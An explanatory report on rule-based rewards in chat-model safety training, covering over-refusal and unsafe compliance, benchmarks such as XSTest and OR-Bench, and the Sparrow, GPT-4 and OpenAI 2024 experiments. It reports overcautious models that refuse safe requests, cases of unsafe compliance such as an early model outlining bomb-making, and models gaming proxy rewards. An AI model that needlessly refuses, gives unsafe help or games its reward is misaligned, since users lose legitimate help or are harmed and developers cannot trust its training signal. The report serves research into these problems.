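# Measured Effects of Rule-Based Rewards on Over-Refusal and Unsafe Compliance

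## Rule-based rewards and the two errors they are meant to reduce

A rule-based reward is a score that developers use to train chat models such as ChatGPT. They write explicit rules for the model's answers, for instance that it should not refuse a safe request. During training, a program or a second language model checks each answer against the rules, and the result feeds into the signal that makes some kinds of answer more common and others rarer. In safety training, the rules target two errors, both defined by the developer's policy. Over-refusal is refusing a request that the model should answer, and unsafe compliance is giving content that it should withhold. Either error is easy to eliminate on its own, so we learn little from measuring only one.

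### How a chat model learns from a reward

A language model is first trained to predict text, so it continues whatever text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large untuned model given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then adds stray facts that look like leftover text from a web page. Turning such a model into an assistant takes three more steps. Lambert traces this recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model.

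Developers start by showing the model questions paired with good answers and training it to reproduce them. Next they collect comparisons: people read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single number. The usual formula ties the numbers to the comparisons as follows, where r is the reward model's score:

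Probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chance that one answer is preferred over another answer to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when the first answer leads by one point.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chat model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Two algorithms are common. PPO (proximal policy optimization, 2017) compares each answer's reward with a helper network's prediction, makes the answer more likely if its reward was higher, and limits how much each update can change the model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization, 2024) uses no helper network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the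 group's average.

If a model gives three helpful answers and one refusal to a safe question, and a rule scores them +1, +1, +1 and −1, the average score is 0.5. Each helpful answer is then 0.5 above the average, and the refusal is 1.5 below it. (GRPO usually also divides these differences by the spread of the scores.) If all four answers had been refusals, every score would have equaled the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the rule on that prompt.

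Lambert stresses that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so a model can learn to score well without answering well. To limit this, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes another remedy, collecting new human comparisons of the updated model's answers and using them to refine the reward model.

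### Why human comparisons can teach too much caution

A reward model learns whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If the preferred answers on sensitive topics are mostly refusals, it can learn to reward refusal itself.

Anthropic's first assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

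*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first model OpenAI trained on human safety comparisons refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, even though the annotators were experienced and had detailed instructions. The problem was the mix of examples in the data. Annotators had to supply varied answers to each prompt, but nobody had told them how often a safe prompt should include a refusal ranked low. Only a third of the safe-prompt data had such an example, so refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The resulting reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost the same as helpful answers. The safety comparisons had this effect even though they made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data.

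Vague instructions cause a different problem, because annotators then fall back on their own habits. Some of OpenAI's annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. Correcting either problem usually means relabelling data or collecting more, and the developers may not notice the problem until training has finished.

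### Adding a score for rules

A rule-based reward gets around the comparisons, at least for behaviour that someone can write down. In its most common safety form it joins the reward model's score:

Total reward = reward model score + rule score

On a safe question, an overcautious reward model might score a refusal 2.0 and a helpful answer 1.8. Training on those scores alone would favour the refusal. A rule that adds 1 for answering and subtracts 1 for refusing changes the totals to 1.0 for the refusal and 2.8 for the answer, so training would favour the answer. The size of the rule score matters as much as its sign, because the same rule would have left the refusal ahead if it had led by ten points.

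The rule score can take many forms. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one of the simplest. A language model, called the grader, marks each written criterion 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the score is the share passed. An answer that meets three of four criteria scores 0.75. OpenAI's version, called RBR, is a weighted sum of graded yes-or-no statements about the answer. Some systems drop the preference-trained reward model and use rules alone. The term "rule-based reward" also covers rewards for correct answers in mathematics, where refusal is not an issue.

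Safety rules have to take account of the prompt as well as the answer, because a refusal is right for one request and wrong for another. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a refusal reward with four cases, where r is a fixed amount:

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | +r | −r |
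| Benign prompt | −r | +r |

A separate classifier determines which row and column apply. If it misclassifies a harmless prompt as harmful, the reward pushes the model towards the over-refusal that the rule was supposed to prevent.

Bai and colleagues had already used written principles in training, but less directly. In their method, a language model uses a principle to pick the better of two answers, and the researchers train a preference model (their name for a reward model) on the resulting comparisons. Mu and colleagues argue that detail can get lost when rules are turned into comparisons and then into a learned score, and that adding the rule score directly during reinforcement learning avoids that loss. They concede that their approach suits behaviour that a grader can judge easily, such as whether an answer contains an apology, rather than harder questions such as whether an essay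 is good.

### The two errors, and why one number is not enough

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) defines over-refusal as declining to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one is possible. One of its examples is a model refusing to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for. Bai and colleagues give an example of unsafe compliance in which a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app for it. Both labels depend on the developer's policy. If a developer decided that shoplifting methods were off limits for everyone, refusing the shopkeeper would be correct.

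A model that refuses everything never commits unsafe compliance, but it over-refuses on every safe prompt. OpenAI's first human-data model, which refused every safe prompt, got a "perfect" score on safety. Liu and colleagues compared their own method with LLM-LAT, an existing method that does not use rule-based rewards. They found that LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers from a small Llama model, but the share of harmless test prompts that the model would answer fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, a drop that can't be seen in the harm figures alone.

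OpenAI's experiment therefore tracks two rates. Not-Unsafe is the share of answers that contain no disallowed content, and Not-Overrefuse is the share of answers to safe requests that are not refusals. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × Not-Unsafe × Not-Overrefuse / (Not-Unsafe + Not-Overrefuse)

With rates of 0.90 and 0.80 the F1 score is 1.44 / 1.70, or about 0.85. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates. For the model that refuses everything the rates are 1 and 0, which an ordinary average would turn into a respectable-looking 0.5, while F1 is 0. (Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually combines precision and recall, so an F1 score for refusals in another paper may not be comparable.)

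The denominator of Not-Overrefuse includes only answers to safe prompts, while that of Not-Unsafe, as Mu and colleagues define it, includes all answers. Answers to safe prompts hardly ever contain anything disallowed, so the mix of prompts in the test changes the Not-Unsafe score even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

A hypothetical cautious model refuses 20 of every 100 safe prompts and produces disallowed content for 10 of every 100 unsafe ones. A hypothetical permissive model never refuses and produces disallowed content for every unsafe prompt.

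| Test set | Answers counted in Not-Unsafe | F1, careful model | F1, reckless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 safe, 100 unsafe | Unsafe prompts only | 0.85 | 0 |
| 100 safe, 100 unsafe | All prompts | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 900 safe, 100 unsafe | All prompts | 0.88 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the reckless model scores highest. Calculating Not-Unsafe over all answers doesn't help the F1 score of a model that refuses everything, but it raises the score of one that answers everything, and raises it more as the proportion of safe prompts grows. This matters for OpenAI's own figures because its human evaluation used 283 safe prompts and 70 that called for a refusal. A model that complied with all 353 would have had a Not-Unsafe of about 0.80 and an F1 score of about 0.89.

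F1 also treats the two errors as equally bad. Swapping rates of 0.95 and 0.80 between them leaves the score unchanged. The total harm from a deployed model's mistakes depends on how often each kind of request arrives and how much harm each mistake does, but F1 accounts for neither. A tutoring service for children and a tool for security researchers could therefore reasonably use different models with the same F1 score.

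### XSTest

XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the test that researchers have used most persistently for over-refusal. It has 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "killing" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Others use figures of speech, or ask about violent acts in video games, definitions, historical atrocities, or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers also made 200 unsafe contrasts by editing the safe questions as little as possible, for example by changing the Python process to a person. There are fewer contrasts because, for the types on discrimination and privacy, one contrast serves two safe questions.

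Three of the researchers sorted the answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, with two judgements on each answer. Any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate. An answer that only suggests doing something else also counts as full refusal. Partial refusal is a mixture, as when a model objects that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time there.

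In the first results, Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully complied with none of the unsafe ones. An early Mistral model refused almost no safe questions but fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues think the Llama models were reacting to single words. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed violence in an explicitly safe setting such as a game, often while acknowledging that the setting was a game.

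Sorting answers by hand is slow, and faster methods give different results. Hand sorting found that Llama 2 fully or partly refused 59.6% of the safe questions. Matching phrases like "I cannot" gave 48.4%, and using GPT-4 as judge gave 36%. The models ranked in the same order under each method, but the rates differed so much that XSTest figures from different papers are hard to compare unless the sorting method was the same. The categories also vary. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), which still uses XSTest to check that a safer model has not simply become more reluctant, has a language model sort every answer into refusal or compliance, with no category in between.

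Röttger and colleagues say that XSTest has "negative predictive power": failing a type of question reveals a specific weakness, but passing does not necessarily show a strength that carries over to other prompts. The questions are short, simple and in English, with no surrounding conversation. The researchers also reject F1's equal weighting, arguing that exaggerated caution makes a model less helpful without obviously causing harm, so some of it is acceptable for many uses if the model is significantly safer.

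The test has also become easier as models have improved. Cui and colleagues call it too simple for newer ones such as Llama 3 70B, which answers nearly all 250 safe questions properly. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Liu and colleagues started from answered 95.6% before they trained it. That leaves 11 questions on which a new method could show an improvement, and a small difference in wording could change the result on two or three of them. XSTest can still show when training has made a model much too cautious, but it can hardly rank good models any more.

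### Other test sets

Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench to address that problem. It contains 80,000 safe prompts, which a language model made by rewriting harmful ones, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. About 1,000 of the safe prompts form a harder subset that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation of 0.89).

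*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million real conversations between volunteers and OpenAI's models. It was not built as a safety test, but at least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of the users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. Researchers who want real unsafe requests can extract them from this collection or from the later, larger WildChat-4.8M. However, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large, irregular spikes of activity in the later months of WildChat-4.8M and excluded everything from September 2024 on.

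CoCoNot covers a wider range of refusals. Safety is one of its five categories, and the others include questions that are incomplete or that nobody could answer. A model can therefore do badly on CoCoNot without producing harmful content, by guessing at an unanswerable question. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes the test set as 1,000 requests that a model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer.

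## Early results from Sparrow and GPT-4, 2022 and 2023

Before OpenAI's 2024 experiment, DeepMind had already used rule scores in safety training for Sparrow, a research chatbot it presented in September 2022, and OpenAI had used them for GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepMind also trained versions of its model without the rule score, so we can credit part of Sparrow's improvement to the rule score. OpenAI published no such comparison for GPT-4, and neither company reported an over-refusal rate.

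### How people judged Sparrow's rules

Sparrow is a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model that answers questions in conversation and can search Google for evidence. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) lists some of Sparrow's rules, including bans on threats, hateful or insulting comments, and pretending to be human. Other rules restrict harmful advice. When a user asked how to hotwire a car, Sparrow declined, saying the advice could lead to breaking the law.

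The researchers collected two kinds of human judgement. In one task, participants saw several answers to the same question and picked the one they liked most, and the researchers used these choices to train an ordinary reward model. In the other, each participant received a single rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and then rated whether it had. People who have to say which of two answers is safer may fall back on their own standards, as OpenAI's annotators did with the suicide hotline. Naming a rule gives them a narrower question, such as whether Sparrow pretended to be human, which is much easier to agree on.

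DeepMind used the ratings from the second task to train another network, the rule model. It takes the conversation and the text of one rule as input and estimates whether Sparrow broke that rule, so one network can check every rule in turn. The rule model is a grader in that it applies written rules, but it learned to apply them from thousands of human ratings.

During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward was mainly the sum of two parts:

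Total reward = normalised preference score + normalised average of the rule scores

Normalising means subtracting a running average from each part and dividing by its usual spread, so that the two parts vary by about the same amount. Without that step, the rules could easily have had little effect on the total. With 20 rules scored from 0 to 1, one flagrant breach lowers the average rule score by at most 0.05, which is small compared with a preference score that varies by several points. Automatic checks for brevity and valid formatting also added to the total.

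Some training conversations began with questions from a public dataset, and others continued real friendly and hostile chats with participants. Chinchilla generated additional hostile questions, and Sparrow also generated conversations by playing both user and assistant for up to 12 statements.

After training, the system generated eight candidate answers to each message and used both models' scores again to choose which one to show the user.

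### What the rule reward did for Sparrow

In the main safety test, paid raters held live conversations with Sparrow and several comparison models, each time trying to make the model break one of 18 rules. The researchers dropped "unsure" ratings and reduced the rest to "broke the rule" or "followed it". Raters got Sparrow to break the rule 8% of the time. DeepMind reports that its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often.

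That original model was Chinchilla, prompted to act as a chat assistant and given no further training. It is a weak comparison because Sparrow differed from it in many ways. Sparrow first learned to imitate good conversations, then went through reinforcement learning with both rewards, and finally had eight answers to choose from. Imitation alone lowered the violation rate. That step also used the rule judgements, because the researchers kept only the hostile conversations in which the model had broken no rule.

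A separate set of training runs comes much closer to isolating the effect of the rule reward. Each run started from plain Chinchilla, without an imitation step, search evidence or selection among candidate responses. The runs differed in whether the reward included the rule scores and whether the training conversations included hostile ones.

Training on the preference score alone produced answers that people liked far more than the original model's, but the model also broke more rules. Adding either the rule scores or hostile conversations reduced violations. Adding both gave the lowest violation rate, and people still clearly preferred the answers to the original model's. The rule reward therefore reduced unsafe behaviour, but the choice of training prompts also mattered, and the 8% figure comes from a system that had several other advantages.

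The gains were also uneven. Training didn't help with the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The researchers had collected less data for these rules, partly to spare the raters. They also suspected that search results supported medical answers and even stereotypes, because they had not blocked internet forums. Many of the people who compared answers had never done the rule task, and the researchers suspected that these people may have unknowingly preferred answers that broke a rule. If so, the preference score, which was the other half of the reward, worked against the rule score during training.

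In both the test conversations and the hostile training conversations, the same kind of rater tried to make the model break the same rules. The 8% rate is therefore decent evidence that the method works on what it was trained for, but little evidence that it works on new rules or other styles of attack.

### Did Sparrow decline too much?

A chatbot could follow every rule by declining everything, so the researchers plotted violation rates against how often people preferred a model's answers. People would usually prefer another answer to a needless refusal, so the preference rate penalizes over-refusal to some extent.

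Sparrow's preference test was poorly suited to measuring over-refusal because few of its 200 opening messages would lead even a cautious model to refuse. Half came from a dataset of requests for explanations, which the researchers had filtered to remove toxic content, and half came from chats in which people were told to ask factual questions. XSTest, which checks whether models refuse safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, did not exist yet, and the preference test had no comparable set of prompts.

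The other main measure of helpfulness was how often raters found an answer plausible and supported by the evidence that came with it. These are the rates for the three types of model when each could choose among eight candidates:

| Model | Gave evidence when raters thought it necessary | Answers with evidence that were plausible and supported |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla with a prompt | 88% | 71% |
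| Imitation training only | 91% | 76% |
| Sparrow | 84% | 78% |

DeepMind presents the 78% as the rate at which Sparrow gives a plausible, supported answer to a factual question. But the figure excludes turns where Sparrow gave no evidence, which would normally include refusals. Multiplying the two columns gives about 66% for Sparrow and 69% for the model with imitation training only. The difference is small enough to be noise, and a missing citation isn't necessarily a refusal. Still, the rule reward could have made Sparrow decline more often without lowering the 78%.

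The researchers tested 631 turns and found that in 7% of them, raters expected evidence but Sparrow gave none. In about half of these, the raters changed their minds once they saw the reply. The rest included medical questions that Sparrow had declined. The researchers counted these refusals as correct because the rules forbade medical advice, but a developer with a different policy might have called them over-refusals.

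### GPT-4's written rubrics

OpenAI's approach needed no human ratings of broken rules. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls the grader a "rule-based reward model", but it was GPT-4 itself following written instructions, not a model trained on preference comparisons.

OpenAI added rule-based rewards to GPT-4's training because ordinary training on human preferences had left the model complying with some unsafe requests and refusing some safe ones. An early version of GPT-4 gave a general overview of how to make a bomb, yet refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to instructions that didn't tell its labellers enough about what to reward.

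The grader received the model's answer, sometimes the user's prompt, and a multiple-choice rubric. A simple rubric offered four choices: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as an evasive one), disallowed content, or a safe answer that isn't a refusal. The training rewarded the model for refusing prompts known to ask for harmful content and for answering prompts known to be safe.

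The full rubric for refusals has 18 options. Five describe complete refusals, from a bare apology to a sympathetic reply about self-harm. Four cover partial refusals, including changing the subject and moralising. Seven cover types of harmful content, and the last two are for harmless answers and anything that fits nowhere else. (OpenAI's 2024 method scores separate yes-or-no propositions instead.)

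In the printed example of this rubric, the grader receives only the answer, so it can detect a refusal but not whether refusing was right. That depends entirely on how OpenAI had labelled the prompt beforehand. Most of the prompts came from consenting users, and OpenAI sorted them with its content filter, GPT-4 and human reviewers.

Medical and legal questions had their own rubric because the policy was to answer them with care. A good answer had to contain a disclaimer, tentative wording and a suggestion to see a professional. It could not recommend a specific dose, pass judgement or tell the user what to do. One of OpenAI's sample phrases for recommending a professional begins with "you should", which is also on the list of wording to avoid, so a grader that applied both lists literally would have failed an answer that used that phrase.

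OpenAI also made training prompts to target over-refusal. Its models rewrote requests for disallowed content into allowed requests that were as similar as possible, and the grader checked that GPT-4 wasn't refusing them. Like XSTest's later contrasts, such pairs make it hard for a model to succeed by reacting to individual alarming words.

### Combining the rubric with the reward model

The scores from GPT-4's ordinary reward model could conflict with the rubric, for instance by being too high for refusals of safe requests. OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting comparisons in the reward model's training data and calculated weights for the rule scores to overcome the reward model's unwanted preferences. In the simplest case, the total reward is the reward model's score plus the rule score multiplied by its weight.

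Suppose the reward model scores refusals up to 3 points above helpful answers, while the rule gives +1 for answering and −1 for refusing. The rule favors answering by 2 points, so its weight must be more than 1.5 for helpful answers to always score higher. Setting the weight far higher is risky because each mistake by the grader then outweighs any real difference in quality between two answers.

Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to imitate synthetic refusals in the desired style, so that the model would already produce some for the rule score to reinforce.

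OpenAI withheld most details of its datasets and training methods from the report, citing competition and safety, so outsiders can't tell how large the weights were or how many comparisons it rewrote. Rewriting the comparisons also changed the reward model itself, so some of the improvement might have appeared without any rule score.

### What improved in GPT-4

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often when handling sensitive requests, such as those about medicine or self-harm. On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, GPT-3.5 produced toxic output 6.48% of the time, compared with 0.73% for GPT-4.

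The 82% reduction is relative, so a fall from answering 20% of disallowed requests to answering 3.6% would count the same as a fall from 5% to 0.9%. The test prompts were also deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often the model answers disallowed requests in everyday use.

All three figures compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and the rule reward was only one of many differences between the two. GPT-4 was a much more capable model. OpenAI had also removed some erotic text from its early training data, used findings from more than 50 experts who tested the model for dangerous behaviour, and collected rankings from labellers who tried to get around its safeguards. OpenAI writes that these steps and the rule reward together made GPT-4 safer than versions without them, but the figures that follow use GPT-3.5 as the comparison. A few side-by-side answers from early and final versions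 of GPT-4 show that the combined changes affected the model's behaviour, but they don't isolate the effect of the rule reward.

The 29% figure comes closest to measuring over-refusal, because refusing a medical question outright could count as a failure. Omitting a disclaimer could also count as one, at least under the training rubric, so the 29% improvement might reflect fewer refusals, more disclaimers or both. The toxicity figure does not measure over-refusal, since a model that refused to continue every fragment would score very well.

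OpenAI tested general helpfulness on 5,214 user prompts, and labellers preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of them. But OpenAI had first removed prompts with any disallowed or sensitive content. An overcautious model would be most likely to refuse prompts on those topics, so a serious over-refusal problem could have gone unnoticed.

The main published evidence that GPT-4 became less prone to refuse safe requests is its response to a question about where to find cheap cigarettes. The later version of the model suggested tobacco shops, duty-free shops and online retailers, which is more useful than the early version's refusal. It also opened by declining to endorse smoking and closed by recommending that the user quit. OpenAI presents this as a reduced refusal, although its rubric lists judging the user's request as partial refusal.

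## How OpenAI's 2024 experiment was built

Under GPT-4's refusal rubric, the grader picked one of 18 descriptions. In the method that Mu and colleagues published in 2024, the grader instead answers separate yes-or-no questions about each response, and a fitted formula turns the results into a reward. The researchers also trained two comparison models, one with no safety data and one with safety data from human annotators. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, says the company had used such rewards in its safety training since GPT-4's launch.

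### The policy

The researchers started from a content policy that covers four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. This policy is a simplified example, not one of OpenAI's real policies. Each area contains several categories of request, and a behaviour policy assigns each category one of three response types.

| Response type | Requests | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|
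| Hard refusal | Illegal sexual content, hateful content, advice on wrongdoing | A brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added |
| Soft refusal | Wanting to self-harm, or asking for methods | A sympathetic apology that declines and gently encourages the user to seek help |
| Comply | Safe requests, including those on the same four topics | A complete, helpful answer |

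All four areas include a "comply" category for requests close to the boundary. For example, the model should comply when asked to classify or translate a hateful text, or to write a story in which a character dies by suicide.

The policy for erotic content requires the model to refuse illegal sexual content and to help with tasks such as translation and education, but it doesn't cover ordinary erotic fiction about adults. Such requests are common in real conversations, so this gap affects how we should interpret some of the tests.

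### Propositions and the grader

Mu and colleagues found that language models judge a narrow question, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. They therefore broke the policy into 21 propositions. Some concern the substance of an answer, such as whether it contains disallowed content or fully complies with the request. Others concern manner, such as whether it judges the user, mentions a safety policy or adds anything to a brief refusal. (Newer models can work from a whole policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that classify messages by reasoning directly from a policy that the developer supplies.)

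The same proposition can count for or against an answer, depending on the response type. Encouraging the user to see a professional is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one. The reward uses 15 propositions for hard refusals, 18 for soft refusals and 13 for safe requests.

For each proposition, the grader received a prompt with instructions, a description of the policy and a few worked examples, and it could output only "yes" or "no". The researchers used the probabilities the grader gave to the two words instead of the word itself, so an answer could score 0.97 for "contains an apology" and 0.55 for "is judgmental". The grader was a model trained only for helpfulness, which the researchers chose because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

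The propositions also determine how likely the answer is to belong to each of five classes:

- Ideal: the desired behaviour, with no flaws.
- Minimum acceptable style: the desired behaviour, with flaws of style.
- Unacceptable: the wrong behaviour, but logical and without disallowed content.
- Illogical: an answer that doesn't follow from the conversation.
- Disallowed: an answer with disallowed content anywhere in it.

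The researchers calculate these five numbers by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define each class, then scaling the results to add up to 1. Multiplication compounds small uncertainties, so a hard refusal that scores 0.9 on each of its three required features (an apology, a statement of inability and no additional content) has a product of only 0.73 before scaling.

### The total reward, with an example

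The reward for an answer c to a prompt p is:

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ w_i φ_i(p, c)

R_rm is the reward model's score. Each φ_i is the probability of a proposition or a class, and w_i is its weight. The sum of the weighted probabilities is the RBR. Including the five class probabilities, it has 20 terms for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for safe requests.

One of the paper's sample prompts asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. In this hypothetical example, the reward model gives a refusal 2.1 and a helpful answer 2.0. Scores this close occurred in the first reward model that OpenAI trained on human safety data. The example's weights come from a side experiment, for which the researchers chose one weight per class by hand and none for individual propositions. The other numbers are illustrative.

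| | Hand-set weight | Helpful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ideal | 1 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Probability of minimum acceptable style | 1/3 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Probability of unacceptable | −1/3 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Probability of illogical | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of disallowed | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rule score | | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| Reward model score | | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Total reward | | 2.9 | 1.8 |

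The reward model slightly preferred the refusal, but the total reward puts the helpful answer 1.1 points ahead.

If the system had labelled the prompt as a request for criminal advice, the same refusal would probably be ideal and would gain almost a full point.

### Fitting the weights

With these hand-set weights, the refusal would still have won, by 3.7 to 2.9, if the reward model had scored it 4.0 instead of 2.1. In the main experiment the researchers therefore fitted the weights to pairs of answers in which the policy ranks one above the other. They chose the weights that minimize a hinge loss:

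L(w) = average over all pairs of max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse answer) − R_tot(better answer))

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by at least one point. In the baseball example, the reward model's scores alone give a loss of 1 + 2.1 − 2.0 = 1.1. Adding the rule score gives 1 + 1.8 − 2.9 = −0.1, so the loss is 0 and the pair no longer affects the weights. In the version where the refusal scores higher, 3.7 to 2.9, the loss is 1.8, and fitting would change the weights until the helpful answer was ahead.

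The fitting procedure also includes weight decay, which pushes all weights towards zero. Together with the one-point margin, it discourages weights that are larger than necessary. OpenAI explains that the rule score should be strong enough to enforce the safety preferences but not so strong that it overrides the reward model, which is still needed to score qualities such as writing style.

The loss includes the reward model's scores, so the fitted weights are specific to that reward model, and a developer who replaces it should fit them again. Refitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights.

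Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers checked the total reward on held-out comparisons. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, the reward model alone did not separate perfect refusals from answers with disallowed content. Adding the rule score ranked the perfect refusals higher. With the largest grader, a flawed answer outscored the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for safe requests. These rates probably understate the error, because the same propositions had helped select the example answers in the data.

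### Prompts and synthetic answers

The safety prompts are about 6,700 conversations that end with a user message. The researchers used 5,871 for training and kept 880 for testing the reward. They found and labeled the prompts with a moderation model called ModAPI, which detects requests for unsafe content and depictions of it. They trained ModAPI along the lines of OpenAI's earlier content filter, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). That filter covers sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment.

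The automatic labels decide which rules apply to a prompt. Human annotators, who labelled the same prompts for the comparison model, agreed with 85% of the automatic "comply" labels, 90% of the "hard refusal" labels and 96% of the "soft refusal" labels. If the 85% rate also holds for the 2,855 training prompts automatically labelled "comply", the rule score rewarded the model for answering roughly 430 prompts that annotators would have marked for refusal.

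Fitting the weights also required answers of known quality, so the researchers generated four for each prompt. For a request that called for a hard refusal, the set could contain one perfect refusal, two refusals with random faults (such as a judgmental tone) and one answer with the disallowed content. A model trained only for helpfulness was told which traits each answer should have. The system then used the grader's propositions, ModAPI and other automatic filters to check for those traits, and tried again if the answer failed. This produced about 27,000 ranked answers without human ranking. The researchers later found that about 300 prompts per response type would have been enough to fit the weights.

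The researchers did label a much smaller set of 518 synthetic answers by hand, marking whether each proposition was true of each answer. This set, called the Gold set, contains 268 answers for safe requests, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. The researchers then repeatedly rewrote the grader's instructions and checked its judgments against their own labels until its accuracy was high.

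### How accurate was the grader?

The researchers tested graders of four sizes on the Gold set. The Large model was comparable in size to GPT-4 but was trained on much less varied data. Medium, Small and XSmall were trained with about 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% of Large's compute, respectively. The main experiment used the Large grader.

| Accuracy on the Gold set | XSmall | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
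| Average over all propositions | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| States inability to comply | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
| Contains disallowed content | 7.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |
| Fully complies | 37.0% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 82.9% |

Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would give about 50%, so the very low figures suggest that the smaller graders often output the same reply regardless of the answer they were grading. On disallowed content, XSmall's 7.4% and Small's 92.5% add up to 99.9%, which would happen if XSmall nearly always output "yes", Small nearly always output "no", and about 93% of the answers contained nothing disallowed. If so, the Large grader's 96.9% is only about four points better than always outputting "no".

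The Large grader scored lowest, at 82.9%, on whether an answer fully complies. This proposition requires a complete and accurate answer, and it is the only one that the detailed rules mark as "desired" for safe requests. The grader was far better at recognising a statement of inability to comply, which has its own weight in the reward for safe requests. The rule score can therefore detect refusals more reliably than it can distinguish good answers from mediocre ones, which still depends mainly on the reward model.

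All these figures come from the same 518 answers that the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions, so the grader was probably somewhat less accurate on new answers. The answers were also synthetic, and models had written many of them to display a particular fault, which may be more obvious than the faults in ordinary answers.

### What each of the three models was trained on

All three models started with the same helpfulness data: example conversations, comparisons that ranked answers only by helpfulness, and prompts with no unsafe requests. The models differed in what the researchers added to this data.

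| | Answers to imitate | Reward | Prompts for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-PPO | Helpful only | Helpful-only reward model | Helpful only |
| Human-PPO | Helpful, plus ideal answers from annotators | Reward model trained on helpful and human safety comparisons | Helpful and safety |
| RBR-PPO | Helpful, plus ideal synthetic answers | Helpful-only reward model plus RBR | Helpful and safety |

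Before reinforcement learning, RBR-PPO was also fine-tuned on synthetic answers that the system had labelled as ideal, including both refusals and helpful replies to safe requests. It therefore differs from Helpful-PPO in the example answers, the rule score and the safety prompts, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of the rule score.

Human-PPO is the closer comparison because it received the same safety prompts and also had ideal answers to imitate. Its annotators had labelled similar prompts for several months and knew the policies. For each prompt, they generated four answers, rated them from 1 to 7, and wrote or selected an ideal answer. A perfect hard refusal earned a 7, a wordy one earned less, and an answer with disallowed content earned a 1. Human safety data made up about 3% of the examples for imitation. The reported results come from a second version of Human-PPO,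 trained after the researchers corrected the data that had made the first version refuse every safe prompt.

Even these two models differ in their prompt labels as well as their reward. Human-PPO's training used the annotators' labels, while RBR-PPO's used the automatic ones. The researchers balanced the safety prompts so that, by the human labels, equal numbers called for a hard refusal and for a helpful answer. By the automatic labels, safe requests were slightly more common. The researchers used each safety prompt once in each model's reinforcement learning.

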